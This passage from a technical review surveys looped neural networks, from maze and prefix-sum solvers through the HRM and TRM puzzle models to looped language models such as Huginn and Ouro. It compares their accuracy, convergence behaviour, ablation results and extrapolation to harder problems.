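The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, that each of Bansal and colleagues' designs reached at any number of loops. The networks trained on 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes or the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The chess column shows accuracy on the next 100,000 puzzles in order of difficulty.

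| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 27 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 61 |
| Looped | 95 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 79 |
| Looped, progressive loss | 98 | 11 | 86 | 0 | 82 |
| Looped, recall | 100 | 96 | 100 | 83 | 82 |
| Looped, recall and progressive loss | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 83 |

Recall accounts for most of the gain on large inputs. The progressive loss makes the networks more reliable on large mazes and lets them solve 512-bit strings in about half as many loops. With both changes, accuracy stayed level as the loops continued, so a user could fix a generous number of loops in advance. The averages exclude any network that scored below 99 per cent on its own training puzzles, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks.

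Bansal and colleagues then tested larger mazes, up to the limit of their hardware. With 2,000 loops, their networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. The 801 × 801 maze took 20,000 loops, an effective depth of 100,004 layers.

In chess, by contrast, every design seemed to reach a limit on still harder puzzles, and later versions of the network have not raised it. Harder chess puzzles don't use a larger board, and their ratings reflect how often people get them wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged that this may be a weak guide to how many steps of computation a puzzle needs. Harder puzzles may instead require knowledge that the network did not learn from the easy ones.

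For tasks with a clear sequence of steps, the number of extra loops needed is fairly predictable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers on relatives of prefix sums, such as tracking the combined effect of a series of shuffles of four objects. For each position in the sequence, they recorded the loop at which the answer stopped changing. In every network that learned the shuffling task, this number grew in direct proportion to the sequence's length, because each loop extended the solved part by a fixed number of positions. With a shortcut, the number would have stayed flat as sequences grew, and with the doubling trick it would have grown with the logarithm of the length.

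Training sets that speed. A network solves v ≈ n / T positions per loop, where n is the length of the training sequences and T is the number of loops in training. Networks trained with as many loops as positions solved one position per loop, and those trained with half as many loops solved two. This formula also roughly fits the older convolutional networks. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs to handle 32 bits in 30 loops, or 1.07 bits per loop, which predicts about 480 loops for 512 bits. With recall and no progressive loss, accuracy peaked at 466 loops. The progressive loss also trains networks to answer after fewer loops, which would explain why networks trained with it were faster.

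### Reaching the same state from anywhere

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a hidden state from one maze would keep a network from solving another. They ran a network on a maze for 50 loops, replaced its hidden state with the state from a different maze, and let it continue. Networks with recall almost always went on to solve the original maze, while networks without recall never recovered. Networks with recall also recovered when the hidden state was replaced with zeros.

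Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) generalised this behaviour in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A looped network is path independent if, for a given input, it converges to the same hidden state wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing a number z with (z + 1)/2 brings it towards 1, whether it starts at 9 or 0. Replacing z with z + 1 is path dependent, since the result depends on both the starting number and how many times the rule has run. Anil and colleagues compare path-independent networks to gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, where more steps always bring you closer to the bottom. A weather simulation is path dependent, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

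Their test for path independence resembles the maze swap. They run the network on inputs A and B until each run ends, then run A again from B's final state and B again from A's. The Asymptotic Alignment score is the average similarity in direction between the first and second end states for the same input, and 1 means a perfect match. On 13 × 13 mazes, a path-independent network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze. A network that scored 0.32 solved 87 per cent, but it solved none when the experimenters searched for a starting state that would mislead it. The same search could not mislead the path-independent network.

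Across many networks, those with higher path-independence scores were more accurate on hard problems after many loops. Some other property could cause both, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, either starting half of the training examples from random noise instead of zeros or varying the number of loops at random. Either change raised both the score and the accuracy on longer strings, and penalizing path independence lowered both. This is good evidence that path independence matters for tasks like prefix sums. It also helps explain the two repairs. Recall lets a path-independent network give different puzzles different answers, just as feeding in x on every pass does in the equilibrium models of Bai and colleagues. The progressive loss starts the graded loops from many different states, much as Anil and colleagues did with random noise.

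One result bears on how long a network needs to run during training. Some networks trained with an effective depth of only five layers, far too few for the state to settle, and performed poorly even on easy problems. After training from mixed starting states, they reached perfect accuracy when they ran for many more loops.

### Forcing the state to settle

Neither recall nor the progressive loss guarantees that the state will settle. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained 30 copies of a small prefix-sum network with recall and measured the spectral norm of each layer in the shared block, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any vector. Most norms were above one. If the whole block lengthened the hidden state by 10 per cent per loop, the state would be about 17 times as long after 30 loops and nearly 200 million times as long after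 200. Networks that behave well at training length can therefore fail with numerical overflow on larger problems.

Their remedy is to make the block contractive, which means keeping its Lipschitz constant K below one. A block f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(a, x) − f(b, x)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖

for all states a and b. With K below one, the state settles at the same fixed point from any start, so the block is path independent by construction. To get there, Bear and colleagues divide each layer's weights by an estimate of its spectral norm, and use only activation functions that never magnify differences. The usual practice of adding each group of layers' output to its input can push K above one, so they take a weighted average of the two instead.

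They keep K only just below one. With K = 0.5, the gap between two states shrinks to a thousandth of its size in ten loops. Each layer passes information only between near neighbours, so the state would settle before information could cross a large maze. With K = 0.99, the same shrinkage can take nearly 700 loops.

The constraint made training much more reliable. Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks of each kind, all far narrower than those of Bansal and colleagues, on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Only 2 of the 30 networks with recall alone exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 of the 30 constrained ones. For mazes, the constrained networks had to train on 17 × 17 examples, because training on 9 × 9 examples often produced trivial solutions that did not work on larger mazes.

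The constrained networks did less well on the travelling salesperson problem, in which the network must find a short tour through a set of cities. After training on 15 cities, their tours of 30 cities averaged 6.0 in length, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.5 for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, studied looped networks that are not forced to converge. They trained many designs for 16 loops on small sets of puzzles, then ran them for up to 128 loops. They did not use the enlarged training data that the small puzzle solvers HRM and TRM depend on. For each network they measured whether nearby hidden states drew together over the loops, kept their distance or moved apart. On sudokus harder than those in training, their own design, whose states drew together, went from 19 per cent correct at 16 loops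 to 34 per cent with more. When they removed a training term that penalizes movement in the last loop, states began to move apart and accuracy fell to 3 per cent. On long additions, a design in the style of the Universal Transformer, whose states did not clearly draw together or move apart, reached 95 per cent at 32 loops and fell to 5 per cent at 128.

They also give a simple condition under which extra loops are harmless. The answer cannot change if the total distance the hidden state will still travel is less than its distance to the nearest state that gives a different answer. For example, if the next loop moves the state by 0.1 and each later loop moves it half as far as the one before, the state will travel 0.2 in total. If the nearest state with a different answer is 0.5 away, the answer will stay the same, whether it is right or wrong. One of their networks, which lacked any built-in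 knowledge of sudoku's rows, columns and boxes, converged more strongly than any other and solved no puzzles.

### When the answer settles and the state does not

Bansal and colleagues believed that their repaired networks converged to fixed points, because the hidden state changed less and less from loop to loop. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, checked this by running two released maze solvers for 3,400 loops. The network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point. The one from Bansal and colleagues ended up alternating between two states on 79 of 100 mazes at 9 × 9 and on all 100 at 39 × 39, though its answer stayed the same. With 3,000 loops, Bansal and colleagues' network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 that otherwise resembled the training mazes, while Anil and colleagues' network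 began to fail on mazes larger than 59 × 59.

Anil and colleagues count a network as path independent if it always ends in the same cycle, even if it never settles on a single state. A rule that halts on convergence won't stop a network that alternates between two distant states, so the network will run until it hits the step cap.

The Universal Transformer can stop each position as soon as its answer appears. This can also go wrong, because a position's answer can be ready before its hidden state is fit for neighbouring positions to use. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the released maze network of Bansal and colleagues. On 32 mazes of size 9 × 9, the network gave the right answer at every loop from 25 to 120. When they froze each pixel's hidden state at the loop where its answer last changed and let the other pixels continue, the network solved none of the mazes. Freezing each pixel two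 loops later solved 28, and four loops later solved all 32. Recording each pixel's answer at the original loop but letting its state keep updating also solved all 32. The maze test covers only one network and 32 mazes, but Zhou and colleagues found the same delay in their transformers.

### Which maze algorithm did it learn?

Solving 99 × 99 mazes after training on 9 × 9 looks like strong evidence that the network learned a general method. An Alignment Forum post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes an attempt to infer that method by retraining the design of Bansal and colleagues, running it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotting the prediction after each loop. The predictions looked like dead-end filling, a standard way to solve mazes by hand. You block off every open square with walls on three sides, other than the start and the goal, then do the same with any new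 dead ends this creates until none remain. Another post, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, reports the same behaviour in a similar network.

The method suits a looped convolutional network well because each square's update depends only on its neighbours, the rule is the same in every round, and the network can update all the squares at once. Solving a bigger maze takes more rounds of the same rule.

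If the network fills dead ends, it should fail on mazes with circular routes. The training mazes had none, because exactly one route connected any two squares. Knocking out walls creates circular routes, and every square on one has at least two open neighbours. Such a square never becomes a dead end, so dead-end filling leaves the whole circle marked as part of the path. Knutson and colleagues built 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with circular routes, and compared the network of Bansal and colleagues with a program that fills dead ends. The two gave identical outputs on 98.8 per cent of the mazes, including wrong outputs where dead-end filling fails. Accuracy dropped quickly as circular routes became more common, and running the network for more than 30 loops did not help.

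In a further test, the network of Bansal and colleagues no longer matched dead-end filling. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end, with only one way out. Knutson and colleagues moved it to squares with several ways out, which makes no difference to dead-end filling. The network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, and it did worse the more exits the start had. The network of Anil and colleagues fell to 94 per cent. The network of Bansal and colleagues had evidently learned something close to dead-end filling that also relied on an unintended regularity in the training mazes.

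More varied training data only partly solved the problem. When Knutson and colleagues removed about one in a hundred walls from the training mazes, accuracy on mazes with circular routes rose sharply. But the new networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their errors no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. Finding the shortest of several routes may need a harder procedure, such as spreading outwards from the start and recording distances, which small mazes may not be enough to teach. This is a guess, because nobody has traced what the retrained networks do.

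A different architecture can learn a different procedure. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a recurrent network whose attention moves along the route from the start of the maze. On some mazes, it kept following the path for more steps than it had in training. Following a path and eliminating dead ends give the same answer on a maze with a single route, so test accuracy on such mazes does not show which procedure a network uses.

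Knutson and colleagues connect the failures to goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. "Mark the shortest path" and "mark whatever is left when the dead ends are gone" give the same answer on every training maze, and the network learned the second. "Goal" may be too strong a word for such a simple rule. The Alignment Forum post, which began as a search for examples of mesa-optimizers, calls the network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points in a maze, but one with too narrow a range of goals to be much use for studying more capable ones. The network probably does not meet the stricter definition of internal optimization, because it removes squares by a local rule and nothing in the observed procedure scores routes against each other. Later work in the same line studied networks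 that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where planning ahead should be more useful because a wrong move can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

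## What do the small recursive puzzle solvers do, and where does their accuracy come from?

The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of easy puzzles and then ran for longer on bigger ones. Since 2025, a family of small looped transformers has instead trained on about a thousand hard puzzles and been tested on new ones of the same kind. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with about 7 million. Most of their accuracy comes from training them to correct a draft answer repeatedly, and from making many variants of each training puzzle. The two-speed design that gave HRM its name adds little.

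### HRM: two blocks at two speeds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took their inspiration from brain regions that work at different speeds. HRM keeps two hidden states and updates each with its own shared block, a four-layer transformer. The fast block updates the low-level state z_L, using the puzzle x and the high-level state z_H:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

After every two fast updates, the slow block updates the high-level state once:

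z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Each segment consists of two of these cycles, or six block applications (24 layers). An output layer then turns z_H into an answer. HRM runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the previous segment's final states, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers.

The two speeds are meant to keep the network from settling so early that its later loops change almost nothing. In HRM, the fast state can settle within a cycle, but the slow state, z_H, then updates, which gives the fast state a new value to settle toward.

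HRM avoids storing every intermediate state in this long chain by using a rougher version of the fixed-point shortcut in deep equilibrium models. The exact gradient formula contains (I − J)⁻¹, which equals I + J + J² + … when that series converges, and HRM keeps only I. Training therefore backpropagates through the last update of each block and treats everything earlier as constant. In the one-number network f(z, x) = a·z + x, with a = 0.5 and x = 3, the exact derivative with respect to a was 12, and the one-step approximation gives 6. The closer a is to one, the more the approximation underestimates the derivative.

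After every segment, training compares the current answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and passes the hidden states to the next segment as its starting point. Wang and colleagues call this deep supervision. Like the progressive loss, it trains the block to improve whatever state it receives.

HRM learns when to halt by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a network estimates the reward each action will bring. The reward for halting is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 if not. The value of continuing is the best value estimated at the next segment. HRM halts when the estimated value of halting is higher, although training sometimes forces a longer run so that the network also trains on later segments. On sudokus it uses fewer than two segments per puzzle on average in training, but runs all 16 at test time.

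### Taking HRM apart

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme contains sudokus on which a good solver program must guess and backtrack 22 times on average, and Maze-Hard contains 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 squares. Both provide 1,000 training puzzles. In ARC-AGI, two or three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the model gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

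HRM solved 55 per cent of the sudokus, 74.5 per cent of the mazes and 40.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. An untied transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, solved no sudokus or mazes and 21 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Chain-of-thought language models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, also solved no sudokus or mazes. HRM solved nearly all the sudokus only after training on 3.8 million puzzles.

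ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden tasks and analysed its components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score is good for such a small model and shows that HRM had not merely overfitted the public tasks.

The hierarchy contributes little to HRM's accuracy. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two blocks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. Some of that gap may reflect the extra computation HRM does.

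The outer loop, which runs one segment after another, mattered much more. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Much of this gain came from training. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Running more segments at test time added less. Wang and colleagues had also found that extra segments helped little on ARC-AGI, though they helped a lot on sudoku.

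Augmentation (adding altered copies of each puzzle) was also critical. HRM trained on 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each ARC-AGI task, answered all of them at test time and took a vote. ARC Prize found that 300 versions worked nearly as well, and that using fewer versions in the vote lowered accuracy less than training on fewer.

HRM also does not receive a task's example pairs when it answers. It receives only the input grid and an identifier for the task, which has its own learned vector. Training on the example pairs has to store the task's rule in that vector and in the weights, so HRM cannot attempt a task that was absent from training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs of the 400 tasks in the test, leaving out 560 other tasks, the score fell from 41 to 31 per cent. Most of HRM's ability on ARC-AGI therefore comes from training on each test task's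 example pairs, without its answers. ARC Prize later described this approach as training weights directly to represent a program that solves the task.

### TRM: one network and a draft

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gave HRM's two states a simpler interpretation. On a sudoku, z_H decodes to a filled-in grid and z_L does not. So z_H is a draft answer, renamed y, and z_L is working memory, renamed z. TRM needs only one network of two layers for both:

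1. Update the working memory six times, each time with z ← net(x + y + z).
2. Update the draft once, with y ← net(y + z).
3. Repeat both steps until there have been three rounds, and backpropagate through the whole of the last round.
4. Measure the error of the draft, adjust the weights, and carry y and z into the next of up to 16 supervision steps.

The same weights can update both z and the draft answer because the network receives the puzzle x only when it updates z, which is enough to distinguish the two tasks. Each supervision step has an effective depth of 42 layers, so 16 steps give a depth of 672. The network decides when to halt using a single output that predicts whether the draft is already correct.

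The table compares the scores, in per cent. TRM without attention mixes the cells of the grid with a fixed set of learned weights.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied transformer | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M on sudoku, 19M elsewhere | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

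TRM's best sudoku score depends on a design that suits a small grid of fixed size and fails completely on mazes. On ARC-AGI, TRM keeps HRM's identifiers and its vote over 1,000 versions. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that TRM's success against larger systems came in combination with heavy augmentation, deep supervision and voting. ARC Prize still gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

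Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one part of the sudoku solver at a time:

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for z and y | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5% |
| Working memory split into six parts | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient, as in HRM | 56.5% |

TRM was barely more accurate than HRM when trained with HRM's one-step gradient. This approximation assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, but HRM applies it after only four updates. Backpropagating through a full round avoids that assumption. Replacing the loops with a fixed-point solver made TRM slower to train and less accurate, so reaching a fixed point is not essential to this kind of puzzle solving. Adding layers also lowered accuracy, probably because a larger network overfits a thousand puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau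 suspects that overfitting also explains why looping works better than a bigger network here, but has no theory to support this.

### Reasoning or guessing?

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answers partway through its loops and thought its sudoku strategy resembled depth-first search, in which a solver tries a digit and backtracks at a dead end. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found a different pattern on individual puzzles. The error on one sudoku usually drops a little, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero, although the average error over many sudokus falls smoothly from segment to segment.

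During the flat stretch, the state often sits near a false fixed point, a stable state whose answer is wrong. Ren and Liu scored each answer by counting repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. In one example they mapped in detail, the false fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count, so the state would have to pass through slightly worse answers to reach the correct one. This looks like an optimizer stuck in a local minimum, but Ren and Liu consider it premature to say that HRM is minimizing anything.

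HRM also struggled with nearly finished sudokus. With one row blank, it sometimes found the answer and then moved away from it, and with one cell blank it sometimes never found the answer. It stayed on the right answer for only about 75 per cent of these easy puzzles. HRM had been trained only on extremely hard sudokus and had little training in leaving a finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved copies to the training set fixed the problem and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

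Giving HRM more attempts helped much more. Swapping the digits of a sudoku consistently, so that every 3 becomes a 7, for example, doesn't change the puzzle's logic. Voting over nine relabelled copies alone raised accuracy to 73.2 per cent, and voting over ten snapshots of the network from the same training run alone raised it to 64.2 per cent. Combining both kinds of voting with the partly solved training puzzles raised it to 96.9 per cent.

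Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, since careful reasoning should gain little from repeated tries. This inference is weaker than their evidence, because many ordinary search programs also restart from new positions when they get stuck. The relabelling result is more telling, because a network that had learned sudoku's rules in a general form would treat a relabelled puzzle the same as the original.

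*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes HRM as refining a solution step by step, which seems to contradict this. But its measurements are averages over hundreds of puzzles, and sudden jumps at different times produce a smooth average. Its interventions show that the high-level state carries the solution forward on sudoku. Setting that state to zero lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 points at the first segment and 26 points at the last, and swapping in the state from another puzzle moved the answer towards that puzzle's solution. On mazes, the low-level state carried the route, which largely settled after the first update. A looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on sudoku, which agrees with ARC Prize's result on the hierarchy.

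### Solutions as stable states

Since both correct and wrong answers can be stable states, a designer can try to make more starting states lead to the correct one. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, train a network so that, for each puzzle, its stable fixed points correspond to valid solutions. These points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. The network can then use extra computation for depth, by looping for longer, or for breadth, by starting from several random states and combining the results. Breadth makes repeated attempts part of the method, whereas Ren and Liu had added them from outside. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose above 99 per cent with the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers, compared with 2.6 per cent for a network without loops.

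*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops looping once it converges and uses more loops on harder sudokus. FPRM beat HRM and TRM at a similar size. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad apply the same principle to language models as well as puzzles.

These models can still waste loops, because a state may keep moving after the answer is ready. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, traced part of the delay to slow oscillations. Close to a solution, they split the state's remaining distance into an oscillating part u and the rest, e. Each loop then does approximately this:

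u ← S·u

e ← A·e + B·u

Each loop, S multiplies the size of the oscillation by r, and A shrinks the rest faster. But B feeds the oscillation into the rest, so eventually both shrink only at rate r. Getting within a distance δ of the solution takes roughly log(1/δ) / (−log r) loops. For δ = 0.001, that is about 10 loops when r is 0.5 and about 340 when r is 0.98.

In FPRM the oscillation flips from one side of the solution to the other, and in HRM it spirals inwards, turning about four degrees per step. Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part once, near the solution, and let the unmodified network continue. The network gave the same answer and settled sooner, by about as much as the formulas predicted. Factoring out the oscillation reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, so oscillation explains less than half of the settling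 time.

Damping the oscillation from the start is a risky remedy. When Park and Rusch halved the oscillation in FPRM before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, though the estimate is imprecise. Halving it afterwards had no effect. This kind of movement seems to help the model find the answer but then delay halting.

Their own network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), instead treats the numbers in each cell's vector as pairs, each a point on a plane. Rotating all of a cell's points by the same angle doesn't affect the answer, because every operation in the block respects such rotations. The halting rule ignores them too, so the network can stop while a cell's points are still rotating together. On Sudoku-Extreme, QRR and FPRM compare as follows, with two layers applied at each step.

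| | FPRM | QRR |
|---|---|---|
| Sudokus solved | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Median steps before halting | 122 | 27 |
| Steps for the slowest 5 per cent | 3,769 or more | 865 or more |
| Correct when the network halts | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Halts within 35,000 steps | 100% | 98.0% |
| Median time per run | 5.4 s | 1.9 s |

QRR was slightly less accurate than FPRM on Maze-Hard, and on mazes with a single route it took a median of 42 steps, compared with 36 for FPRM. The sudoku comparison is uncertain because FPRM solved only 83.7 per cent of puzzles when Park and Rusch trained it themselves.

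HRM normally stops after 16 segments, but on the sudokus Park and Rusch analysed, its state took a median of 1,032 layer applications, or 43 segments, to come very close to the solution's fixed point. This supports Jolicoeur-Martineau's doubts about a training method that assumes the state has already settled.

### Beyond the grid

Sudoku suits repeated correction unusually well. The network has a full draft of the grid from the first loop, it can change any cell in every loop, and only one answer is right. Training also compares each segment's draft directly with the correct grid. TRM can produce only one fixed answer per puzzle, and Jolicoeur-Martineau lists questions with many acceptable answers as future work. The results show that a tiny network can learn to repair drafts of one kind of puzzle very well, but not that it learns a method it could apply to another kind, since each puzzle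 type needs its own training run and ARC-AGI needs a learned vector for every task.

Loops can help with language too, if the model starts with general knowledge. Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, took six pretrained models that choose among fixed answers and trained them to repeat their middle layers up to four times. In one task, a story describes where objects stand relative to each other, and the model must choose how two of them are related. Training stories had at most five statements. On stories of six to ten, looping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the three models that read text in both directions, and by 2.5 to 10 points in the three that read left to right. In one model, the number of statements at which accuracy fell halfway to chance rose from 6.4 to 9.6. On kinds of problem absent from training,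 the average gain was only 0.8 to 4.5 points, and accuracy fell on some individual test sets.

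## How are language models built to loop, and what do extra loops buy?

Unlike the small puzzle solvers, which each learn one kind of puzzle, a looped language model has to predict ordinary text. That takes many stored facts as well as computation, and repeating a block of layers adds computation without adding storage. Huginn, the first looped language model with billions of parameters, ran its block about 32 times, but most of its successors run theirs two to four times. Extra loops raise scores up to about the number used in training, after which scores level off or fall. For the same amount of arithmetic, separate layers still predict text better than repeated ones, although a looped model can do better when memory limits training speed.

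### Huginn: four layers, 32 times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens. It has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts. Two ordinary entry layers turn the tokens x into a table of vectors, e. A shared block of four layers updates a hidden state s for r loops, and two ordinary exit layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

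e = entry(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = block(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = exit(s_r)

Huginn stores eight layers of weights and has an effective depth of 2 + 4r + 2 layers at r loops, or 132 layers at 32 loops. The four entry and exit layers hold about 1.5 billion parameters, the shared four-layer block holds another 1.5 billion, and the table that converts between tokens and vectors holds the remaining 0.5 billion. At 32 loops, the model does about as much arithmetic per token as a 50-billion-parameter model that doesn't reuse layers, since 32 × 1.5 + 1.5 is 49.5.

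Much of the design comes from the maze solvers. The vectors e enter every loop, as in the recall networks of Bansal and colleagues, and a learned matrix shrinks the combined input back to the usual width. Geiping and colleagues justify this by comparing the loop to gradient descent. To minimize an error E(z, y) that depends on some data y, gradient descent repeats

z ← z − η∇E(z, y)

where η is the step size. The data appear in every step, so a block that received them only at the start could not carry out this procedure in a stable way. The random starting state encourages path independence, as it did for Anil and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the number of the current loop, as the Universal Transformer does, but the resulting models could not extrapolate to more loops.

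During training, the number of loops varies at random around a mean of 32. Most draws fall below the mean and a few go far above it. Every machine uses the same draw for a given small batch, so none sits idle while others finish more loops. Training backpropagates through only the last eight loops, so memory use does not grow with the number of loops. The entry layers still receive a training signal every time, because e feeds into those eight loops too. Each layer rescales its vectors before and after both of its main steps. Small test models trained about as well with simpler rescaling, but the large model needed this version.

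### What the loops bought

The table gives accuracy in per cent on four multiple-choice tests, with the loop count changed only at inference. Guessing scores 25 per cent on each. ARC-Easy and SciQ contain science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU has exam questions from dozens of subjects.

| Loops | Effective depth | ARC-Easy | SciQ | HellaSwag | MMLU |
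|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 49.1 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 65.1 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 69.5 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Nearly all the gain comes by the sixteenth loop. The easy science questions need about eight, and even with 32 loops Huginn scores only a little above chance on MMLU, as one would expect on a test that mostly requires knowledge. Loops matter more on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Huginn solved none with one loop and about 42 per cent with 32, writing out its working in both cases. Geiping and colleagues also averaged the weights of 75 checkpoints saved late in training, and this version solved 47.2 per cent with 64 loops. The averaging accounts for part of the rise from 42 per cent, so doubling the loops from 32 to 64 added at most a few points.

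Training improved the loop more than the layers around it. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 53.6 to 69.9 per cent with 32 loops, but only from 34.0 to 34.9 per cent with one loop.

These figures don't show whether looping was a good use of computation. Geiping and colleagues trained an untied model with the same number of parameters on 180 billion tokens, and it solved 2 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 10 per cent for Huginn at the same stage. But Huginn had used many times more arithmetic by then. They estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an untied model with 32 billion parameters, and say that a proper comparison at equal arithmetic remains to be done.

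The Huginn paper allows a rough comparison with an untied model, an early checkpoint of AI2's OLMo 2 32B that had also been trained on 800 billion tokens. The checkpoint scored 59 per cent on MMLU and 80 per cent on HellaSwag, far above Huginn. Huginn led by 12.6 per cent to 5.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 23 per cent to 18 on the programming test HumanEval. Huginn's training data leaned heavily towards code and mathematics, so its lead on those two tests may not come from the loops. The gap in general knowledge is too large for the data alone to explain.

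### Ouro and the move to fewer loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times Huginn's total. Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers, so each loop repeats the whole stack. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and four loops give it an effective depth of 96. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, which Zhu and colleagues made by duplicating the 24 layers partway through training, and four loops give it an effective depth of 192.

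Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. They think this happened because small disturbances grow as gradients pass back through many loops. They cut the count to four and kept it there.

With four loops, the smaller Ouro scored 82 per cent on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 60 per cent for Qwen3 4B, an untied model from Alibaba with almost three times the parameters. On MMLU, Ouro scored 67 per cent and Qwen3 4B scored 73. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, meaning quality for a given number of weights. Computation is no more efficient, because applying 1.4 billion parameters four times takes as much arithmetic per token as applying 5.6 billion once. The models' training data also differed, and Ouro's later training stages were rich in mathematics, code and worked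 answers.

A controlled test by the same group helps explain the pattern of strengths. Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers to memorize biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, each with five attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. Looped and untied models of the same size both stored about two bits of information per parameter, and looping four times did not raise that figure. Storing more facts therefore takes more weights, however many times a model loops. The group found that loops did make it easier for models to learn to combine facts.

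Developers can also add loops to an existing model. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* cites work by McLeish and colleagues, who added recurrence to pretrained language models in 2025 and, like Huginn's developers, sent the training signal through only the last few loops. The six models of Berghaus and colleagues, which gained most on longer versions of problems they had trained on, were also converted from existing models. Conversion takes much less compute than training from scratch, but nobody has yet measured a converted model's loops on the scale used below.

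### Is a loop worth as much as more parameters?

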